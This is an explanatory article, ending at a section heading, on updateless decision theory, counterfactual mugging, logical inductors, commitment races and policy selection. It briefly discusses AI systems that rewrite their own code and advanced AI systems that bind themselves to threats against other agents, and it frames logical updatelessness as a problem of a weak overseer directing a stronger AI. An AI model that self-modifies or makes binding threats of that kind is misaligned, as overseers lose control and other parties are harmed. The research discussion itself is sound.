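# Updateless decision procedures for agents that grow more capable, and the problems that test them

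## Updateless agents and what it means for one to grow

An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned what it now knows. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does for each thing it might observe or come to believe. Under most theories of rational choice, the agent instead updates its beliefs on everything it has learned, then picks the action that looks best. The two approaches usually recommend the same action. They differ when another party has predicted or copied the agent and has already acted based on how the agent would behave in circumstances that may never arise.

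Wei Dai proposed the first updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), posted on the online forum LessWrong. The theory is simplest for an agent that starts out as capable as it will ever be. An agent that keeps thinking and gets better at it is a harder case, because its early version has to judge policies using beliefs that its later version will find crude.

### Expected utility, priors and updating

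In the textbook picture of a decision, an agent picks one of several acts, and the outcome depends on both the act and the state of the world, which the agent does not control. The agent's credence in a proposition is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it thinks the proposition is. Its utility for an outcome is a number for how much it wants that outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility multiplied by the agent's credence that the outcome will follow if the agent takes the act. A ticket that costs $2 and pays $10 with probability 0.3 brings an average net gain of 0.3 × $10 − $2 = $1, so an agent that cares only about money buys it. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, points out that the main rival decision theories all require the agent to maximise expected utility,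 but they differ in how they define it.

An agent's prior with respect to an observation is the set of credences it holds before making that observation. Suppose balls are drawn without replacement from an urn containing five red balls and five white ones. Before the first draw, the agent's credence that the second ball will be red is 1/2. If the first ball is red, four of the remaining nine are red, so the agent updates its credence to 4/9. To update by Bayes' theorem, an agent multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. An updateful agent updates and then chooses the action with the highest expected utility under its new credences. An updateless agent keeps using its prior and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under that prior.

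Despite the name, an updateless agent can follow a policy that responds to evidence in as much detail as one likes. Dai shows this with the same urn. Before each draw, the agent announces a probability that the next ball is red, and it earns a logarithmic score for accuracy. The best policy by the prior is to announce the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. A Bayesian would announce the same probabilities, though this procedure never performs a Bayesian update. What the agent announces after a red ball affects its score only in the cases where a red ball was drawn, so the other cases make no difference when comparing possible announcements.

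### The counterfactual mugging

Sometimes the other cases do not drop out. The standard example is the counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posted to LessWrong in 2009, a few months before Dai's theory appeared. In a version with smaller sums, from *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), an imaginary being called Omega, which predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega predicts what the agent would have done on heads, and gives it $100 only if it would have paid. The agent knows all of this. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the $10.

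By the agent's current beliefs the matter is simple. The coin is heads, the $100 is out of reach, and paying is a loss of $10 with nothing in return. An updateful agent refuses. Before the toss the sum looked different:

`paying: 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45`

`refusing: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0`

An updateless agent still judges by this calculation after it has seen heads, so it pays.

Nesov set the payment at $100, demanded on tails, and the prize at $10,000, so the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss. He also ruled out other reasons to pay. The agent first hears of the game after the toss, so it could not have signed a contract binding itself to pay. The offer will not be repeated, so a reputation for paying has no value. The coin is deterministic, so the agent cannot appeal to parallel worlds in which it collects the prize. The remaining question is whether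 a prize the agent would have received on heads can justify paying $100 on tails.

Common sense favors refusing. The argument for paying is that an agent that refuses on heads would, the day before, have wanted to bind itself to pay. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference article on LessWrong, calls this dynamic inconsistency and finds it in both of the leading decision theories. Evidential decision theory judges an act by the outcomes one should expect on learning that one has taken it. An agent that follows it will agree to pay if asked before it sees the coin, but will refuse afterwards. Causal decision theory judges an act only by what it causes. An agent that follows it will agree to pay if asked before Omega scans it to make the prediction. After the scan it will refuse, even if the coin has not yet landed. Both kinds of agent have a motive to modify themselves before such a game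 begins, which the article considers a hazard in an AI system because self-modification is risky.

Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is fallible. Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability q, whether the agent would pay or refuse. The paying policy is then worth −$5 + $50q and the refusing policy $50(1 − q), so at these stakes paying is better whenever q exceeds 0.55, which is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

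The calculation depends on the prior. A commenter under Nesov's post invented a second being, No-mega, who gives the prize to agents that would have turned Omega down. Suppose the agent faces a closed box that holds No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. With the stakes above, paying is worth $45(1 − p) and refusing is worth $100p, so refusing is better once p exceeds 9/29, or about 31%. This example is better read as a warning about what the agent is relying on than as an objection to paying. The agent's choice is right if its prior gave sensible weights to the situations it might meet, but an agent with a foolish prior will make bad commitments and keep them.

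The same problem arises without Omega when someone keeps a secret from a person who knows them. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, illustrates it with a card game. Alice receives a card that is either high or low, and may show it. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and the rules reward him for stating it honestly. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing, since Bob will then say 0. But if Alice is a player who shows low cards, Bob, who understands her well, will infer that a hidden card is high. She will then lose a full dollar whenever she draws a high card, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob can only say 1/2, and she loses 25 cents each time. So, judged by the prior, Alice should hide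 a low card even though showing it would save her 25 cents.

### From one action to a whole policy

Dai's post describes the agent as a program, S, that receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data and returns an output Y. The world is a larger program that runs S. For each possible Y, the agent considers how the world-program would run if S returned Y on input X, and it returns the Y whose consequences it likes best. Dai writes the counterfactual mugging as a few lines of code. In the heads branch, the world runs S on the input "heads" and takes $100 if S pays. In the tails branch, it runs Omega's prediction of S's output on "heads" and adds $10,000 if the prediction is that S would pay. S's output on "heads" therefore affects both branches, and the agent counts both. If the agent starts with $100, it ends up with an average of $5,050 if it pays and $100 if it refuses.

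This first version now goes by the name UDT 1.0. In the notation of Demski and colleagues, slightly simplified, it is:

`π*(o) = argmax over a in A(o) of E_p( u | π*(o) = a )`

Here o is the observation the agent has received, A(o) is the set of actions open to it, u is utility, p is the prior, and π* is the agent's own policy. E_p(u | π*(o) = a) is the expected utility under the prior, given that the agent responds to o with action a. Argmax picks the action for which this is highest. UDT 1.0 does not condition on o itself, as an updateful evidential agent would, so its average is not confined to worlds in which o occurred.

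The formula has a flaw that shows up when the agent has to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which an experimenter offers the agent a red button and a green one. After the agent presses one, the experimenter erases its memory of the press but not of the rules, tells it that this is the second round, and has it choose again. Pressing green both times earns $10, pressing red both times earns $5, and pressing one of each earns nothing.

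The best outcome is for both instances to press green. But UDT 1.0 optimises one response at a time and treats the other response as a fact about which it has a credence. Suppose the prior puts 90% on the other instance pressing red, regardless of what this one does. Pressing red is then worth 0.9 × $5 = $4.50 and pressing green 0.1 × $10 = $1, so the agent presses red. The other instance has the same prior and makes the same calculation, so it presses red too. They finish with $5, and their belief that the other would press red comes true because they both held it. At these payoffs, any credence above two-thirds that the other instance will press red leads to this outcome.

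How badly UDT 1.0 does here depends on its prior. An agent certain that its two instances always match would compare $10 with $5 and press green. The failure also requires the two rounds to look different. Demski and colleagues observe that if the experimenter never mentioned which round it was, a single response would cover both and UDT 1.0 would choose green. The failure can also occur when the other instance is only simulated. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone shows the agent a coin and offers it $10 or $20, but pays nothing if a simulation of the agent that saw the other face would have chosen differently. UDT 1.0 can choose the $10.

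Dai repaired the flaw in a post of 2010 by having the agent choose its entire policy in one go. This is UDT 1.1:

`π* = argmax over π in Π of E_p( u | π* = π )`

Π is the set of all policies. In the button game there are four, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and the agent chooses the one worth $10. It doesn't need to predict what its other instance will do, because it is choosing for both.

That security takes a lot of computation. An agent with two actions and a hundred possible observations has 2¹⁰⁰ policies to compare, roughly 10³⁰, whereas UDT 1.0 would compare two actions for the one observation that arrived. A less obvious drawback is that the agent does all its thinking at the beginning. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes UDT 1.1 as a calculation that the agent performs before it uses any input. If the agent remembers the policy it chose, it can look up its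 answers from then on and never has to calculate an expected utility again. Demski and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a powerful agent this way, since a realistic one has to do some of its thinking when it meets a situation.

### Three ways an agent can grow

Both formulas specify how a later agent should treat an earlier agent's judgement. How hard that is depends on what has changed between the two, and "growth" covers quite different kinds of change.

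One way an agent can grow is by observing more, such as how a coin landed, what a letter said, or which ball came out of an urn. An updateless agent can handle this without changing its policy, because the policy already specifies what to do for each thing it might observe. Demski and Garrabrant add the condition that the earlier self must be able to foresee every situation. A Bayesian prior that contains all the possibilities meets this condition by construction.

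An agent may also grow by getting more computing time. It receives no new data and reasons by the same methods, but for longer. Imagine a machine that pays $1 for correctly naming the 87,653rd digit of π as odd or even. When the early agent fixes its policy, it has not computed the digit, so either answer looks to be worth 50 cents. An hour later it has computed the digit. But a policy that lists responses only to outside observations has a single entry for this machine, and that entry is a guess. By following it, the agent would lose half the prize on average, despite now knowing the answer. A natural fix is to add entries for the results of calculations. But to judge such a policy, the early agent needs credences about what its calculations will show, and those are hard to obtain.

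The deepest change is in the agent's methods of reasoning. A later agent may discover a proof technique, concept or hypothesis that its predecessor could not express. Demski and Garrabrant think this is unavoidable for an agent smaller than the world it inhabits. Such an agent cannot represent every possible world at the start, so it must be able to think of new ones, and its earlier self therefore does not know enough to make all the decisions. They describe a related tension between an agent and a more intelligent successor that it designs. The designer has all the power in one sense, because it decides what the successor will be, but the successor has all the power in another, because it is so much more intelligent. The designer cannot list responses to ideas it is unable to have, so it can at most form a view of how the successor thinks.

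A system that improves over years would make new observations, gain computing time and come up with new ideas, all at once. Distinguishing these changes still matters to anyone assessing a design, because a procedure that handles new observations well may fail when the system has an extra hour to compute, and one that handles the extra computation may fail when the system comes up with a new idea.

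Decision theory has mostly excluded such cases by assumption. Barnett explicitly states the usual idealisation that the agent has unlimited computational resources for working out its credences and utilities, so it has nothing to gain from more computing time. Dai did not make that assumption. He gave his agent a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies beliefs about the consequences of each output, but he did not specify how it does so, and he called the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem. Ten years later, Demski and Garrabrant still listed combining updatelessness with that kind of uncertainty among the major open problems.

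### Logical uncertainty and logical inductors

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the result of a calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains it with the example of someone who knows a computer's program but not its output. If the output depends on a coin toss they didn't see, they have to look at the coin to find out. But if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and they haven't had time to work it out, their uncertainty is logical and they can resolve it by thinking.

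Ordinary probability theory can represent uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is 7. Any statement implies a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is 7, and a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure that the digit is 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. Under these laws, a reasoner that knows the definition of π can't be uncertain about the digit just because it hasn't done the arithmetic yet. An agent that will benefit from later computation has this kind of uncertainty by definition, so the prior in the two UDT formulas cannot be an ordinary Bayesian prior.

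The best-developed substitute is the logical inductor, introduced by Garrabrant and colleagues, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements as market prices and revises them daily. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents expresses a probability of 50%. Alongside the market, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. The prices form a logical inductor if they can't be exploited by any trading strategy that a computer could run in polynomial time, which loosely means that the work doesn't explode as the days go by. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) outlines what counts as exploitation. The possible value of the trader's holdings must rise without limit over time and must not also fall without limit, where "possible" means consistent with the theorems published so far.

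A small case shows how a ban on easy profits can produce good beliefs. Suppose that on each day n the market prices the statement "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells one share a day gains 20 cents on average and can continue forever. The criterion rules this out, so the price has to move towards 10 cents, even though nobody has yet computed the digits in question. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors learn such regularities, often long before they could check the individual cases, and that their beliefs become fully consistent in the limit. A logical inductor also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, which is encouraging in an early agent that has to decide how far to rely on a later one.

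The same mechanism explains why a young logical inductor deserves so little confidence. A trader can make only a finite profit from a thousand days of bad prices, and the criterion forbids only unlimited profit. Anyone could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and the result would still be a logical inductor, a property Garrabrant and colleagues call closure under finite perturbations. On any given early day, the market might price "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" at nearly a dollar each. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold in the limit, or asymptotically with poor bounds on how long one must wait. They also consider the algorithm impractical and point out that it does not make decisions.

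The weakness is serious for an updateless agent because the early prices are its prior. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor that has barely started can believe almost anything, so the commitments that look best by its beliefs will be close to arbitrary. An updateful agent with the same bad start would replace those beliefs as its prices improved, but an updateless agent that followed UDT 1.1 exactly would keep using them to judge its policies. Running the inductor for longer before choosing a policy improves the prior, but by then the agent has also worked out facts it might have preferred to treat as open. It is then in a similar position to someone who hears of Omega's game only after seeing heads, when paying no longer looks attractive.

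One promising approach is to let a policy depend on the agent's beliefs. Demski and colleagues replace the observation with the full list of those beliefs, so that a policy becomes a function from states of belief to actions. The early agent facing the digit machine can then adopt the rule "name whichever parity I come to believe in" without knowing which parity that will be. If the later beliefs are correct, the rule earns $1, where a fixed guess earned 50 cents on average. To prefer the rule, however, the early agent must already expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than a guess, and the criterion does not guarantee that the prices of the first days will reflect that expectation. Another difficulty is that a full description of the agent's beliefs on any day is far longer than any statement the inductor has priced by then. It is therefore unclear whether a policy fixed by the early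 agent can profit from what only the later agent can work out.

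## What committing early gains and what it costs

An agent that fixes its policy in advance can earn an expected $45 from Omega, but it can also bind a later, better-informed version of itself to a guess about a digit of π. Designers of updateless procedures want the gain without binding the later agent to the guess. This is harder when other agents watch and respond.

### What a design has to do

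A design should keep the gains of commitment, even in cases like Omega's game, where the agent had no chance to bind itself beforehand.

A decision procedure should also use what the agent learns later. Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) describes an agent that has already paid Omega once. A week later, Omega makes the same request and explains that it is using the same coin toss. The agent pays again because its prior still gives heads and tails even odds, which makes every later payment as sound as the first. If Omega returns every week for a year and asks for $10 each time, the agent hands over $520 on a coin toss whose result it has known since the first week.

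According to Demski's earlier *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), an agent would ideally avoid this kind of rigidity by having early beliefs that reflect everything later calculation might turn up. A policy chosen using those beliefs would then respond sensibly to the results. At the least, the agent should recognize how poor its early beliefs are, so that it puts off choosing. Demski knew of no method that achieved the ideal, and logical inductors do not guarantee even the minimum at early times.

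The agent should have no motive to rewrite itself, which is a stronger condition than consistency. Philosophers call a chooser "sophisticated" if it predicts what it will do later and makes only plans that it will carry out. If such an agent hears of Omega's game before the toss, it foresees that it will refuse to pay if the coin lands heads. It therefore never plans to pay, and so never breaks a plan. But it would accept an offer to alter its code so that it would pay, because the alteration is worth $45. Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which an agent would reject such offers and so keep its design, a property they call tiling.

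Finally, the early agent must be able to compute its choice with the resources it has. UDT 1.1 fails this requirement because it has to compare every possible policy.

An updateful agent uses everything it learns and is comparatively easy to run, but it refuses to pay Omega and would welcome a change to its own decision procedure. An agent that never departs from its first policy avoids this conflict with its earlier self, but it keeps acting on any mistakes in its first beliefs. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* treats this as a general problem, in which consistency over time is a useful standard of rationality but can conflict with learning when taken to extremes.

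### Handing control to a stronger successor

In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, Garrabrant (2017) traces the difficulty to the question of who is in control. If an agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only by observing, one can treat the initial agent as the only agent, because its successors carry out its policy without thinking.

An agent that learns logic cannot work this way. Its first version is too small to hold a function that maps every possible mathematical discovery to an action, so it has to choose a complicated program for its successors to run. Garrabrant concludes that an agent updateless about observations gives control to a simple policy that it understands, whereas an agent updateless about logic gives control to a more powerful agent that it does not understand. He classes the second case as a problem of robust delegation, in which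 a limited agent tries to direct a stronger one. Usually the limited agent is a human and the stronger one is an AI system, as when people try to get an AI system to accept correction or to learn what people value.

Garrabrant argues that a single agent must stay at the center of control throughout if past and future selves are never to want different things. This center must be simple enough for the agent to follow in its first steps, and the later agent, however powerful, must keep optimising on the center's behalf.

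The argument explains why the logical case is hard, but it doesn't rule out a compromise. The early agent fully understands the short rule "Name whichever parity I come to believe in," though it doesn't understand the process that will produce the belief. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, which Demski posted in 2017, relies on this difference. A short computation picks the rule, and a longer one supplies the beliefs that the rule uses. The early agent then needs some reason to think that using those beliefs will leave it better off. A theorem shows that it will if no other agents are around.

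### Why free information helps a lone agent

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility never lowers its expected utility by looking at free evidence before it acts. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) describes two forerunners of this result: an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

Suppose the agent can either choose an act a now, or first learn the answer to some question and then choose. Call the possible answers E₁, E₂ and so on. The two options are worth:

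`choose now: max over a of Σ P(E_k) × E(u | a, E_k)`

`learn first: Σ P(E_k) × [max over a of E(u | a, E_k)]`

An agent that learns the answer to a question before choosing can pick the best act for each answer, while an agent that chooses now must pick one act for all of them. The first agent could still pick that same act whatever the answer, so learning can't leave it worse off in expectation.

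A farmer can drill a well for $40 and has a 0.3 chance of striking water worth $100. Drilling blind has an expected value of 0.3 × $100 − $40 = −$10, so the farmer doesn't drill and gets nothing. A free and reliable survey raises the expected value to 0.3 × $60 = $18, because the farmer now drills only if there is water. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends Good's result to evidence that shifts the agent's credences without making anything certain. An updateless farmer does equally well, because "drill if the survey finds water" is one of the policies the farmer compares and has the highest expected value under the prior.

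The proof assumes that looking changes the agent's beliefs and nothing else that matters to the outcome. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" without that restriction. In Omega's game, for example, an evidential agent agrees to pay only if it decides before it sees the coin, so a free look costs it an expected $45, and it would pay up to that amount for a blindfold. Looking doesn't affect the coin, but it changes what the agent will do on heads, and Omega's payment depends on that.

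Good's argument also assumes that the agent revises its credences by Bayes' theorem, so its present credence in any statement equals the average of the credences it expects to have later. This may not hold for an agent that grows by thinking, because a logical inductor need not satisfy the condition early on. Judging by its early credences, such an agent might expect to lose from further thought even when no other agents are involved.

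### Chicken and the value of not looking

The game of Chicken shows how information can hurt when the other party is an ordinary opponent instead of an all-seeing predictor. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each cell gives the payoff to the first driver, then to the second:

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |
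| **First driver goes straight** | 10, 0 | −100, −100 |

In a game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver does best to give way. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) generalises from this case to agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats themselves. When two such agents interact, whichever commits first can largely dictate what the other does.

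Suppose a driver must either commit to going straight without looking, or look first and respond as well as possible. Let p be the probability that the other driver has also committed blind. If the other has committed, a blind commitment ends in a crash, while a driver who looked would swerve and get 0. If the other has not committed, a blind commitment makes the other swerve and earns 10, while two drivers who both look will, let us assume, both swerve and get 5. The options are worth:

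`commit blind: 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p`

`look first: 5(1 − p) + 0p = 5 − 5p`

Committing blind is better only if p is below 5/105, or 1 in 21. If a crash meant losing 1,000, the threshold would fall to 1 in 201.

The earlier choice of whether to commit is itself a game of Chicken, with the same payoffs as the original. Two drivers who commit get −100 each, two who look get 5 each, and if only one commits, that driver gets 10 and the other gets 0. If each driver commits with probability 1/21, neither can gain by changing that probability. They then average about 4.76 each and crash once in 441 meetings. If both could be relied on to look, they would get 5 each and never crash.

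Mistaken beliefs do far more damage. Suppose both drivers put the chance that the other has committed at 1%. Each calculates an expected payoff of 8.90 from committing blind and 4.95 from looking first, so both commit and both get −100. Their calculations are correct, but their prior about the other driver was wrong, and by committing blind they gave up the chance to find that out.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), consider a version in which the other driver is a perfect predictor who moves first, and Alice sees that move before making her own. If her policy is to go straight whatever she sees, a normal predictor foresees this and swerves. But she may be facing a "crazy" predictor, who goes straight regardless. With their payoffs, a policy of never yielding loses Alice 10 against a crazy predictor and nothing against a normal one, while a policy of yielding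 loses her 1 against either. She should therefore refuse to yield only if the chance of a crazy predictor is below 1 in 10. They are especially concerned about the case where Alice commits before she has thought of crazy predictors, and they propose ways for her to revise her prior once she does.

Kokotajlo notes that "first" in these races refers to the order in which each agent learns about the other as it thinks, not to clock time. At any point, an agent yields to the commitments it has learned of so far. Two agents can therefore both commit years before they meet, without knowing of each other. He imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but disagree about what bullying is. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

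Such standards can conflict. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units of a resource, the second can use at most 50, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, which here means about 67 for the first and 33 for the second. If the first agent has committed to accept no less than 67 and the second no less than 50, their minimum demands add up to 117 units, more than the 100 available, and each sincerely believes the other is making an unfair demand.

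Kokotajlo argues that being clever enough to foresee such a disaster may not save agents from it, because the incentive is to commit before becoming that clever. He answers the objection that costly fights are rare among people by arguing that software can bind itself far more firmly than a person can, just by altering its code, and that reputation may restrain it less. He presents all this tentatively and is not certain that the problem is a big one. But he recalls that when he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he had no way to hold himself to it.

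### A race to decide with the least information

Updateless agents are especially prone to such races because they want to settle how they will use information before they have it. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski describes an updateless agent as wanting the option of moving first in every game. This helps against an updateful opponent, which learns the agent's policy and responds as best it can. When two updateless agents meet, they enter what Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision", in which each wants to fix its policy before the other does and also wants to know how the other's behavior will depend on that policy.

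To commit before others and be simple enough for them to predict, an agent has to decide quickly and by crude methods. This makes the decision worse, because choosing a whole policy is harder than choosing one action, and choosing how to choose policies is harder still. Demski argues that two agents choosing policies early are in the same position as two agents choosing actions late, except that they have more options and less time to think.

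UDT 1.1 can coordinate with itself in the button game because both instances have the same prior. Two separate agents have no reason to share one. People's assumptions tend to agree because people have spent a long time learning about the same world, and agents that set aside what they have learned lose the source of that agreement. Demski compares such agents to people who each step behind a veil of ignorance to be impartial but cannot tell whether it is the same veil.

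Demski suspects that agents can coordinate only by learning about each other through repeated play, real or imagined. But repeated games have many stable outcomes, and some are terrible for everyone. He ends up thinking that it still makes sense to be updateless about observations but not about logic, though he is uncomfortable with this position because he doubts that the two can be cleanly separated.

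Wei Dai agreed with much of this in the comments. He suggested using computing power to find better decision theories before using much of it to apply one, since any theory may have flaws that others can exploit. Another commenter denied that thinking more could make an agent exploitable, and gave the example of an agent that swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will swerve. Dai asked what a human should do against such an agent if it had vastly more computing power and could simulate the human's decision. He said he would go straight, because the agent would foresee this and swerve, so the weaker reasoner would win. The commenter conceded that he would go straight too, as long as he trusted the agent's proofs.

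The commenter cousin_it was more resigned, arguing that no strategy is best against every possible opponent, so decision theory should solve the part of the problem it can and accept game theory as a limit on the rest. Demski replied that he was not looking for an unbeatable strategy. He wanted an account of multiplayer games as satisfying as the one for single-player games, where decision theory at least identifies the best choice given the player's uncertainty.

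### Whether an agent can have both gains

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on updatelessness about logic, argued in 2024 that no procedure can get the full benefits of both learning and commitment. His example is a version of Omega's game that uses the parity of the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin toss. An agent that expects to play has a reason not to learn the digit, because once it knows the digit, it will no longer care about the case in which the parity is different. It also has reasons to learn the digit, which might be useful in situations it cannot foresee. The same conflict arises over every fact that another party might use, including facts about how that party thinks.

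Soto argues that an agent can't escape the tradeoff between learning and committing early by learning everything and then deciding which facts to act on, because that decision is itself an act. If the decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can exploit the dependence just as they could before. Otherwise, the agent has made an updateless commitment, with whatever risks its prior carries.

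Soto concedes that the conflict disappears when the agent knows exactly where a fact will matter. If the digit will be useful only when a quiz host asks for it, the agent can commit to computing it then, answering, and forgetting it. Real agents rarely know this much about their future. Before Soto, *Doubts about Updatelessness* had already questioned whether agents can achieve full updatelessness, rather than just the partial kind that policy selection provides.

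Soto's other concern is that a bad prior can trap an agent. An agent that has thought about commitment races for three seconds may conclude that thinking further is dangerous, because it might discover that its opponent is stubborn and feel obliged to yield. It then commits to aggression and resolves not to act on whatever would have corrected its prior. Soto compares full updatelessness to staking everything on a bet with a high expected value, which makes a few agents very rich and ruins many others. Updateful agents lose less when they are wrong, but others can exploit them repeatedly. Soto does not claim to know which kind would do better in the long run.

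The strongest reply under Soto's post defends optimising in advance and denies that an updateless agent has any reason to fear information. It can learn whatever it likes, because it responds to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Only an updateful agent has cause to stay ignorant, because it may respond to a fact in a way its earlier self would regret. Soto accepted this and said that describing agents as "scared" to learn was a simplification. The agent still has to use its prior to decide in advance which facts its actions will depend on, so agents with different priors will decide differently and may clash.

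The reply is right about what updatelessness means, but a designer still faces the difficulty. The policy an agent picks using its prior is best only in expectation, and only according to that prior. The two drivers who each thought the other had a 1% chance of committing were following such a policy.

Another commenter proposed that agents be updateless about observations and fully updateful about calculations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, which removes much of the pressure behind commitment races. It would lose when Omega's game depends on a digit of π, but the commenter accepted this loss because such games seem rare. Soto objected that bargaining between agents that model each other can have the same structure, and that other agents may not show the same restraint. This is still the least demanding option for a designer, and the case against it depends largely on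 how often such situations arise.

Another suggestion was to make bullying unprofitable. An agent that finds the other driver has committed to going straight could go straight too with some small probability q. With the payoffs above, the bully then expects 10 − 110q, which is less than the 5 from mutual swerving if q exceeds 1/22. If q is 5%, the agent loses 5 on average against each opponent who commits anyway and gains 5 from each would-be bully who foresees the response and swerves, so the policy is worthwhile only if it deters more than half of those who would otherwise have committed. Soto thought the policy reasonable in many practical cases, but pointed out that an opponent might in turn resolve to punish ideas of fairness that differ from its own. Whether to expect such opponents again depends on the prior.

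### Keeping faith with a past self

Some of the disagreement is about what to call rational. Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that an agent should bind its later self to a profitable plan if it can. But he adds that binding turns the later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision. On this view, the value of having been bound to pay Omega gives an unbound agent no reason to pay. Philosophers have long debated whether a rational agent can be resolute, meaning that it sticks to a plan against its present preferences. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that it can. According to some, it can be rational not to reopen a settled question. According to others, an agent should judge ways of deliberating instead of single acts, and then act as the best way of deliberating requires.

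In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied proposes using decision theory to determine which choice is best now, and commitment theory to determine what an agent should have bound itself to do. An agent that resolves always to do what it would have been good to have committed to then behaves as an updateless agent does. It pays Omega out of something like loyalty to its past self, without having to claim that paying is the best choice now.

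Schmied tests the idea on a harsh case adapted from the philosopher Will MacAskill. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times has left two transparent boxes, and the agent must take one. The right-hand box holds a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. The predictor put a live bomb in the left-hand box only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing a bomb there, would take the right-hand one. The agent sees a bomb in the left-hand box. By the prior, a policy of taking the left-hand box even when it visibly holds a bomb carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death, while the alternative makes hours of cleaning almost certain. Unless death is at least 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning, the policy of taking the left-hand box is better, so an agent that stays loyal to its past self takes that box and burns to death. Describing the choice as loyalty only makes it easier to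 understand why anyone would make it.

Schmied does not think this is the best account, and he thinks a full defense of updateless choice would need claims about what is real. One reader objected that it is better to look for an account on which an agent should always do what is rational than to concede that it must sometimes force itself to be irrational. Another, replying to Schmied on his own site, observed that people seem to manage without such sweeping commitments and might lock in bad ones by mistake. That danger is greater for an agent that started out reasoning poorly. Its past self may have had no opinion about the situation it now faces, so to be loyal to that self, the agent must first work out what that self would have wanted.

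## Choosing a policy early and carrying it out with later computation

Policy selection is a general decision procedure in which the early agent chooses a program that specifies how to use its later beliefs. It generalizes rules such as "name whichever parity I come to believe in". Demski described it in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, hoping to get the behavior of an agent that is updateless about logic without needing a full theory of such an agent.

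### The procedure

Imagine a numbered series of decision problems. The number n identifies the problem, and it is also the number of steps for which the agent can run its logical inductor before it has to act. A function f(n), much smaller than n, fixes how long the agent thinks before it chooses a program. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the inductor for m = f(n) steps.
2. Using the prices at that stage, estimate the expected utility of following each program in a finite set S(n), and choose the program with the highest estimate.
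3. Run the inductor on to step n.
4. Feed the later prices to the chosen program and take the action it outputs.

Every so often the agent explores, which means that it chooses a program at random in step 2. In notation slightly simplified from Demski's:

`best(n) = argmax over p in S(n) of E_m( U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p )`

`policy(n) = a random program from S(n) if exploring, otherwise best(n)`

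`action(n) = policy(n) applied to P_n`

Here P_n is the full list of prices after n steps, E_m is the expectation under the prices after m steps, and U(x) is the agent's utility in problem x. The early prices replace the prior in UDT 1.1, and the later prices replace the observation.

The first formula refers to an unspecified problem x because n may be too large for the market to have priced statements about it by step m. The early agent judges a program by how well it expects the program to do across all the problems for which it would choose at this same stage. If f is the cube root, rounded down, these are the 30,301 problems numbered from 1,000,000 to 1,030,300 when m = 100. Demski expects this to do little harm, since the chosen program will see the later prices and can respond to the details of problem n. He also assumes a stronger inductor than usual, one that even traders with exponential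 running time cannot exploit, so that the early prices of statements about m are good.

### Slow growth and exploration

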